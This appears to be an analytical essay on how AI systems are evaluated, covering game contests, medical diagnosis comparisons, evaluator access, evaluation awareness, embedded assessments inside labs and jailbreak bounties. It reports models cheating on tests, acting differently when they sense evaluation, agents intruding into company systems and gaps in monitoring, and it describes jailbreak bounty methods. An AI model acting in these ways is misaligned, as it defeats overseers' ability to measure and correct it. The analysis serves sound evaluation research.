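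AlphaStar looked less invincible under the new terms. Its best rating was 6,275, with Protoss, while the researchers estimated TLO's at 6,334. They calculate the chance of winning as Φ(*d*/568), where *d* is the difference in ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *d* = −59, AlphaStar would win about 46% of games against a player of TLO's rating, whereas an earlier version had beaten TLO 5–0. The camera and the cap explain only part of this change, because the two results also involve different versions and maps, and TLO was playing an unfamiliar race when he lost 5–0. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* reported that AlphaStar couldn't beat the very best players.

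AlphaStar played the online games under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to possibly face it but did not know when they would. The anonymity kept opponents from treating AlphaStar differently and from studying it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

### OpenAI Five and the restricted game

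Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls one *hero*, and the heroes' abilities combine in complicated ways, so choosing them before the game (the *draft*) is a skill in itself. The full game had 117 heroes, of which OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, could play 18 in summer 2018 and 17 when it faced the world champions the next year.

In August 2018 OpenAI's program played three games before an audience against a team of very strong players, most of them former professionals. OpenAI (2018) reported that the program drafted its own heroes for the first game, estimated its chance of winning at 95%, and won, although human observers had thought the line-ups about even. It won the second game too. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's heroes, and they picked the worst combination they could. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% and lost.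 The program and its opponents were the same in all three games, so this is good evidence that the draft alone can decide the result.

The short list of heroes helped the program more than it helped the humans. Eighteen heroes can fill two teams in C(18,5) × C(13,5) ways, or about 11 million, and OpenAI had its program estimate the chance of winning for every one. With 117 heroes, there would be about 22 quadrillion. The humans had spent years learning to draft from the full list, and most of that knowledge was useless here.

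Less than three weeks later, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. A third party had chosen the line-ups, and OpenAI had given up an unusual rule about couriers, the units that bring supplies to heroes. Previously, each of its heroes had an indestructible courier, which kept delivering healing items so that the heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have to retreat. Now the whole team shared one that could die, as in the ordinary game. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) said the company did not believe the courier change had caused the losses. It may be right, since the opponents were also much better, but the program had trained with a single courier for only six days. Because the line-ups, the courier rule and the opponents all changed at once, two games can't show which change caused the losses.

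In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation. It had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the program was not learning the new ones fast enough to reach professional level in time, so the match limited both teams to 17. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists further limits, such as a ban on items that let a player control several units at once. Human-written scripts bought the program's items and ran its courier.

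The paper gives the program's average reaction time as 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical human responding to a visual cue. These averages are close, but they don't measure consistency. Irpan recalls an earlier showcase in which a human chose a hero that jumps into a group of enemies and traps them. The program disabled that hero every time it jumped, which no human team would manage.

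OpenAI knew that beating one team did not show that OpenAI Five could handle everything people might try, so it opened the program to the public for four days in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, including 3,140 that the human side abandoned and OpenAI counted as wins. Counting these as wins is partly justified because people often quit when they are losing. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

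The more important problem is that 99.4% is the share of games the program won, though Berner and colleagues at one point describe it as the share of human players it defeated. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat the program at least once, and Canaan and colleagues note that one team won ten games in a row. OpenAI had said that Arena was meant to find out whether anyone could reliably beat the program. Ten straight wins suggest that at least one team could, but an average over thousands of casual games nearly hides this.

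### What the doctors could look up

In June 2025 Microsoft researchers released *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about MAI-DxO. This system diagnoses illnesses by having a language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, one of whom argues against the leading theory. The researchers built their test for it from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis. One language model supplies the findings, and another marks the diagnosis using criteria that physicians wrote.

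MAI-DxO scored 85.5% at its most accurate setting, while 21 physicians averaged 19.9% on the 56 newest cases. But the researchers had told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, because they wanted to measure what the physicians knew unaided. The rule was sensible, since the cases are online and a search might turn up the answer. Search engines also now show AI summaries, which would have made this a test of one AI system against another.

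The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that doctors use textbooks, guidelines and colleagues in practice rather than working unaided. All 21 doctors in the study were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. The researchers also asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent about 12 minutes on each. MAI-DxO's designers had 248 older cases from the same series to develop it on.

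The version that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 relaxed the ban on reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports scores of 83% for MAI-DxO and 36% for physicians with reference materials. Physicians without them scored 22%, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Textbooks and internet searches therefore raised physicians' scores by 14 percentage points and cut MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to 47.

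Journalists covering the study could choose between its two comparisons. The subheading of 박's report describes the tool as 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, while *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate.

The lead is still very large. Even the best physician in the preprint reached only 41%. If some physicians in the later study found the published cases online, their 36% is too high and the true lead is bigger. On more ordinary emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. This is strong evidence that the system outperforms a generalist working alone on written cases like these, but it doesn't show how the system compares with the people who would treat such patients. 박 reports the same objection from the technology site TechCrunch, and Nori and colleagues had themselves asked whether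 the right opponent was one doctor or a whole hospital team.

### One model with two scores

In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and up to 85.5% inside a harness called MAI-DxO. The choice of harness can change scores by much more than that.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but only 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

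Rankings can flip as a result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That was almost nine points higher than OpenAI's model on the same setup, but comparing it with the 100% that OpenAI's model scored on a different setup would put OpenAI's well ahead.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The 100% shows what the model can do when someone equips it well, which a company planning to use it would want to know, and an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should too. The 70.3% is better for comparing models, but a standard setup may suit one company's models more than another's, so a good comparison would also give each model its own best harness. ARC Prize made the problem easy to see by publishing both numbers.

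### When someone else runs the contest

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That earned 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

DeepMind had arranged for the Olympiad's own coordinators to mark its proofs, and its announcement quoted the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its proofs. Thang Luong of DeepMind objected on X that the official marking guidelines were not public, and that one point less would have meant silver instead of gold. The companies also argued about timing, because OpenAI announced its result first. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited because the Olympiad's board wanted the students to get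 their applause first. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that an organiser had asked OpenAI to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so.

Luong was right that a company can't award itself an Olympiad medal, and the dispute was more about the medal than the mathematics. OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check, and a marker has much less discretion over a complete proof than over a partial one.

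Even with official marking, the Olympiad said it could not validate the companies' methods, how much computing they had used or whether humans had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that students who would have missed a bronze medal under the normal rules might win gold if their team leader gave them several days instead of a few hours, let them use textbooks and work together, and handed in only the best attempt. He advised against simple comparisons between results when the competing teams had picked their own methods.

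Metaculus, a forecasting website with no frontier model to sell, has more control over its contests. It asks people and bots about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers, and scores their forecasts against what happens. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before.

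Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 in spring 2025. On Metaculus's usual scale for comparing two forecasters, a point is a difference of 0.01 between the natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. On that scale, a 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome *e*^0.20 ≈ 1.22 times the bots' probability, and a 0.26-point lead means about 1.003 times.

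In the same summer, bots won one Metaculus contest and tied another. The Cup ranks individual entrants, while the other contest pools ten forecasts on each side. Pooling cancels out many individual mistakes, so a team of professionals is harder to beat than any one of them. But if the organiser picks the ten best bots by their scores on the same questions, the result could overstate the bots' skill, because some of the ten will just have been lucky.

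## Access: what an evaluator can see and touch, and for how long

An outside evaluator of a language model has to work with whatever access the developer provides, whereas two Go players see the same board. That access may be the app everybody else uses or a desk in the company's office with a staff laptop.

Specialists usually describe access as black-box or white-box, with a *grey-box* level in between for evaluators who can see a few of a model's internal signals. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which drew on 39 experts for a project supported by Google, reports that the field has no agreed minimum level of access. The European Commission's code commits developers who sign it to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but does not define appropriate access.

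These labels describe only how far someone can see into the model. They leave out whether the safeguards are on and whether the evaluator can examine anything besides the model, such as the company's own monitoring. Dividing access into five levels covers more of what evaluators get.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | What customers get, safeguards included | What a customer can get from the product this week | What the model underneath can do |
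| Black-box use before release | Inputs and outputs of a version not yet on sale | This version has a flaw, and there is still time to fix it | The released version will behave the same way |
| Version without safeguards | The model with refusals and filters removed or reduced | What an attacker who got past the safeguards could do | The safeguards work |
| White-box inspection | The model's internal workings, and often the means to alter them | The model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test | The company supervises the model properly |
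| Employee-like access | Staff, documents and live systems | The company's monitoring caught, or missed, what the evaluators tried | The parts they did not examine are sound |

A developer can mix these levels, for instance by removing the safeguards but withholding access to the model's internals. Finding a problem takes less access than ruling one out, because an evaluator who fails to get the public app to produce malware can't tell whether the failure was due to the model, the safeguards or their own technique.

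### Safeguards that change what the tester is testing

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic said in its launch post that separate AI systems called *classifiers* would screen requests to Fable 5. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any request that seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, and the user would see a notice.

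This was a mild nuisance for most customers, but it meant that anyone measuring Fable 5 got some answers from a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes the trouble this caused several testing organisations. Most used the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, where a flagged question got a refusal unless the tester had enabled switching to Opus. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus automatically and recorded the change in a separate log entry rather than in the answer.

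Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second highest of any model. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. The difference implies that Opus correctly answered about 38% of the questions, or two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. Neither score is what Fable 5 would have achieved by answering every question itself, and testers with only the public product could not find that out. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave nearly the same score (75.14% and 74.92%), presumably because few of its questions touched the flagged subjects.

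The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to hand over its secret questions. Anthropic had started keeping all requests to Fable 5 for 30 days to help it catch misuse. Anthropic had promised not to train on the data, but a test-maker has to write new questions if the old ones leak.

A careful tester could at least find traces of these safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on a safeguard that left none. It applied to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user could not see. Anthropic described this in a paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document in which it sets out a model's tests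 and safeguards.

An evaluator who asked Fable 5 for help with AI research and got a poor answer therefore could not tell whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had weakened the answer. The ability to speed up AI research is one of the dangers that evaluators test for, so this was a bad place for a hidden limit. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of all traffic, but it might affect almost every request from someone testing this skill.

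Criticism began within hours of the release. One critic called the policy "secret sabotage", and by the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner. Under the new policy, users would see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for refusals.

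Anthropic's worry about probing was reasonable, but it justified hiding the limit only from the public. The company could have told evaluators in private which answers it had weakened. Now that the limit is visible, testers can set the affected answers aside, which solves most of the problem, but they still can't see how the model would have answered those questions without the limit.

Other developers run similar layers. OpenAI describes classifiers on GPT-5.6 that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. A test of what the public can get from a product should include such a layer, but the result may go out of date whenever the developer retunes the layer.

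### Before release, with the safeguards off

OpenAI removed this source of confusion for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version of it, and the raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its harness and its updated answers to a questionnaire.

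Cheating also made the model very hard to measure. It cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally reports a *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a human if the model succeeds at tasks of that length half the time. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

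METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Although METR had better access than most evaluators, it had to rely in part on OpenAI's own figures for its main conclusion.

This kind of access also could not have shown why a later model misbehaved less, however well the tests had gone. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would catch something worse. But if the next model misbehaves much less, OpenAI may have trained it to behave better, or the training may have made it better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because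 doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluation awareness makes black-box results unreliable. A deceptive model that recognised its tests could behave well in all of them and badly afterwards, and an evaluator who saw only its answers would have no way to know.

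Apollo's main evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on its o3 model. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it then acted covertly. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, as one would expect if awareness of being tested was the cause. Deletion alone would have been weaker evidence, because removing text might change a model's behaviour for unrelated reasons.

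If the runs with the passages removed fairly represent ordinary use, the first result gives an evaluation differential, as Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term, of 13.2 − 24.2 = −11 percentage points. The unedited test would then have understated the misbehaviour by almost half.

A black-box tester could not have run this experiment, because it required editing the model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning is also not enough to detect whether a model suspects a test. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model said it suspected a test 0.8% of the time, while tools for examining its internal states detected unspoken signs of awareness 6.5% of the time. A different tool, which describes internal states in ordinary language, has found unspoken signs of awareness 16% of the time.

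This makes some apparently good news hard to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs referred to being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5's had. The newer model may be worse at detecting tests, or it may detect them without writing that down.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have, at a minimum:

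- the raw chain of thought
- versions of the model with reduced safeguards
- *fine-tuning* access, which allows further training of the model
- *intermediate activations*, the internal values a network computes on the way to an answer
- all the relevant tools.

METR's list of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol includes the first two but doesn't mention fine-tuning or activations. Apollo also asks for any method the developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness. Anthropic suppressed it in Mythos Preview and an earlier model by dampening the internal patterns linked to it, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

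Apollo would benefit from the access it is asking for, but its figures come from work that the developers did themselves or took part in, so the developers can't easily dismiss them. However, Apollo goes further than its figures when it asks evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. If a model breaks into a computer during a black-box test, it has the skill, whether or not it recognised the test. The argument is much stronger for tests that a model passes by behaving well, and for low scores on dangerous skills, since a model might underperform on purpose. White-box methods also have a version of the Fable 5 problem, because a model with some of its internal activity suppressed is not quite the model that customers will use.

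### Evaluators inside the building

Even complete access to a finished model can come too late to reveal signs of scheming. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these signs can appear partway through training and no longer be visible by release. During one stretch of o3's training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator needs access to intermediate versions of the model to see a change like that.

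Other risks lie outside the model. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its agents' internal traffic, but that figure did not show where the gap was. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

An *embedded assessment* is meant to find such gaps. The evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, and can question staff, read internal documents and test live systems. Outsiders have carried out two of these assessments.

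According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the first pilot was at Anthropic, where an employee had proposed it. In an account dated 26 March 2026, METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to people without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

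This is good evidence that embedded access can find things remote testing would miss, but weak evidence about Anthropic's monitoring as a whole. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account does not cover whether the right people reviewed the alerts in time. The arrangement was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned, and the findings may soon be out of date because companies keep changing their monitoring.

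METR ran the second pilot at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in, with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the period the three investigators could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI requested.

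Those terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded two things OpenAI had said publicly, that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May and that they went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July. The investigation can therefore support detailed claims about one attack, but it can't show whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

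The access was also narrower than "employee-like" suggests. The investigators talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### What short deadlines do

The visit to OpenAI was supposed to last two days at the end of July. OpenAI then invited the investigators back for two more days in early August and two in mid-August, for a total of six days.

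The extra days changed the evidence the team had. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. That selection showed how intrusions happened, but it was a poor basis for estimating how common anything was. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team already had some of these. The extra time also let the investigators correct mistakes. For example, they had thought that a word that kept turning up in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but on the last visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

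Computing power limits how much testers can do in a given time. Transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), too many for the investigators to read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. OpenAI raised the agents' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The agents made errors that the team took some time to notice, and METR expects that others remain.

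Deadlines also affect elicitation, because when a model fails a task, the evaluator needs time to work out whether the model, the instructions or a broken tool caused the failure, and then to rerun the test. Finding flaws takes time too. Suppose a flaw takes ten days to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same at every moment. The chance of still having missed it after *t* days is then *e*^(−*t*/10), which is 82% after two days, 55% after six and 12% after three weeks. Real testers first need time to learn how a system works, so a very short visit is probably even less likely to find the flaw than these figures suggest.

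A short testing window makes a clean result more likely, even if the safeguards are weak. Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in "a brief initial testing window". Anthropic was candid in mentioning this, but a reader can't tell whether the institute needed another week or was never going to succeed.

### Designing an embedded assessment

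In September 2026, after the two pilots, Charnock and colleagues set out the choices a developer and an evaluator would have to make before the next one. They want the scope of assessments to include at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models stay aligned (keep to their developers' intentions) throughout training and use. METR's pilot at Anthropic covered part of the first. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet assessed the second, and doing so would expose some of a company's most sensitive security settings.

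The choices about duration and timing all involve some trade-off.

| Option | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Both sides can plan for it | It may end with questions still open |
| Flexible period | Evaluators can follow up surprises | The cost is unpredictable, and the sides may disagree about when to stop |
| Continuous presence | Evaluators see changes as they happen | It ties up staff, and evaluators may grow close to their hosts |
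| Visit by invitation | Easy to arrange | The developer may invite people when it expects good news |
| Regular visits | Results are comparable over time | The developer can prepare for them |
| Visit after a set trigger | Attention goes where the risk has changed | The developer has to report the trigger |
| Unannounced visit | Evaluators see ordinary practice | Security checks are hard to arrange at short notice |

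Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, because AI companies change their internal systems so often that a report can be out of date within months. They compare this to the US nuclear regulator's practice of keeping at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised outside reviewers something similar, with desks, company laptops and ongoing access. Where a continuous presence is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits of flexible length, plus extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

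Charnock and colleagues and Apollo Research both propose that outside evaluators get the same depth of access as the developer's own staff, but they define this parity differently. Apollo bases it on the company's internal evaluations, so outsiders should get access equivalent to what those evaluations used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Charnock and colleagues base it on staff roles, so evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would also get anything else they asked for, unless the company had a specific reason to refuse and told them what it was.

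Apollo's rule is easier to check, but it gives outsiders little if the company runs few tests of its own. Charnock and colleagues' rule avoids that problem, but it still depends on what the company allows its staff to do. At OpenAI, neither the investigators nor the company's own researchers could question the main model, which satisfied parity but ruled out the most obvious experiment.

### Security and trade secrets

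Developers object to deep access mainly because it could lead to leaks. Hurel and colleagues list ways this could happen, including theft of the model, stolen login details and access left on by mistake after the work is done. Criminals or a hostile state might find it easier to break into a small evaluation group than into the developer.

Working in the developer's offices reduces some security risks, because evaluators can use the company's own machines and nobody has to send passwords or sensitive data over the internet. But it also makes trade secrets harder to protect. Evaluators may overhear conversations and learn how a team approaches a problem, and they keep that knowledge when they leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, separate rooms, limits on what evaluators can take away and a waiting period before they may join a competitor. They argue that with a strict enough waiting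 period, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival immediately.

Companies also worry that evaluators will find something embarrassing, or that a court will later demand the documents they shared. While these assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing to take part. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept the risks, since an assessment that could not uncover anything unwelcome would reassure nobody.

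The objection about secrets is serious, but it mostly supports controlling what leaves the building. It is a much weaker reason to limit what evaluators may look at while they are inside. Tight controls also have drawbacks. Escorts slow the work down, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence.

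## Bug bounties: what counts as a break and what a clean result shows

Unlike an embedded evaluator, who works in the developer's office, a bounty hunter gets a login and a page of rules, and often has to apply for them. The rules specify which products and kinds of flaw are in scope, who may enter, what counts as success, who judges it, how much it pays and what the hunter may say afterwards.

In ordinary software, it is seldom hard to decide what counts as a break. If a bug hunter finds a way to read strangers' email, the company's engineers follow the same steps and see whether the email appears. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for ordinary security flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

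A jailbreak is harder to judge. A model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. An answer about a dangerous chemical might be a usable recipe or information found in a school textbook. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a disagreement about how much this matters. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, argued that AI is more complex to test than software because it is probabilistic and its harms are hard to define. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, thought that finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software.

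They are probably each right about different flaws. An engineer can check whether an AI agent leaked a customer's files, but judging whether a paragraph on toxicology is too helpful requires a toxicologist or a scoring rule used in place of one.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty mostly pays for the first kind. It covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold gives the judges something definite to check, but it excludes an attack that works 40% of the time, which would hijack about 400 of every 1,000 agents it reached. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI sends them to separate private bounties.

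### Anthropic's invited bounty

Anthropic has published more about its jailbreak bounties than OpenAI has. It used its first large bounty to test *constitutional classifiers*, which filter a model's inputs and outputs according to a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounty's terms.

About 800 people applied through the bounty platform HackerOne, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and told them how the defence worked. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half that of an average answer from a model without safeguards. Language models wrote the marking scheme and marked the answers. Hunters could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions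 it covered. For most of the programme, they could try again after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports got passing answers to all ten questions, so Anthropic announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It reported that 183 active participants had spent more than 3,000 hours trying, counting people as active if they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the filters at least three times. The best estimate was 4,720 hours, but Anthropic cautiously used the low end of its range.

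The result depended heavily on the bounty's requirement that a jailbreak work on all ten questions. The paper defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a field. Nine reports passed on at least seven questions, so with a threshold of seven, Anthropic would have counted nine universal jailbreaks instead of none.

However, the pass mark may have been too generous. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the marking scheme and contained less useful information than their scores implied. When they required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five questions. But as the researchers acknowledge, hunters needed only half that detail to get paid and had no reason to look for more, so the stricter count may understate what they could have extracted.

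Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Anthropic also excluded one report that had seemed to succeed, because a mistake in the set-up had let some text through after a filter flagged it. Excluding it was fair for a claim about the filters, but a claim about the whole product would have to count it, since an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

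Another reason not to apply the result to a product is that the version the hunters attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A filter that blocks that much will also block a lot of attacks. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated attacks, but that test did not include people who could study the filter and adapt their attacks to it.

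### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system guarded by the newer technique, and it reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told people at once whether they had passed. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not change the filters during the event.

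Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak, that another was borderline and that the other two did not meet its criteria. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic would have had a clean result to announce if it had scheduled five days of testing instead of seven. Counting everyone who got all eight answers would have produced four breaks.

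Anthropic says that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker has no grader and would have to test the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic would also watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered the filters, and could update the filters when somebody got through. Both points are reasonable, though a real attacker also isn't limited to a week.

The grader made some mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic calculated that re-running the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and re-marked the work of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

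### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose each hunter has the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* hunters fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the 183 people in the invited bounty, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.6%. The clean result is therefore good evidence against any rate higher than 1.6%, but we can't use it to tell lower rates apart.

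A success rate of 1.6% would be alarming for a popular product, because 1,000 similar attackers would produce about 16 successes. Even a rate of 0.3% could matter, since 1,000 similar attackers would have a 95% chance of at least one success, while a group of 183 would have a 58% chance of none.

The public demonstration had almost exactly that rate, with one universal jailbreak among 339 participants. The groups are not quite comparable, since Anthropic's chart shows 339 as the number who passed the first question, and the two events used different filters and questions. But if the invited bounty had tested a system as easy to break as the one in the demonstration, it would have produced a clean result more often than not.

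Counting hours instead of people gives a similar result. The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at that rate, the chance of finding none in the invited bounty's 4,720 hours is *e*^(−4,720/3,700), or 28%.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an outside bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", as ITPro reported. A system known to be breakable would have a 76% chance of passing a 1,000-hour bounty, although that figure relies on a rate estimated from only one break. A clean result from such a test therefore can't be strong evidence of safety by itself. With 95% confidence, 1,000 clean hours rule out only rates higher than about one break every 330 hours.

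All these calculations assume that future attackers will resemble the hunters in skill, time and motive. In some ways the hunters had an advantage over most criminals, because Anthropic had explained the defence to them and given them feedback. But the 183 active hunters averaged only about 26 hours each, for a prize of at most $15,000, while a well-funded group could keep specialists on the problem for months.

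The attempts were probably not independent either. If twenty hunters begin with the same well-known tricks, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, so the true upper limit may be higher than 1.6%. And once someone posts a working jailbreak online, others need hardly any skill to use it, so the chance that anyone succeeds matters more than the average attacker's chance.

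### A clean bounty that missed universal jailbreaks

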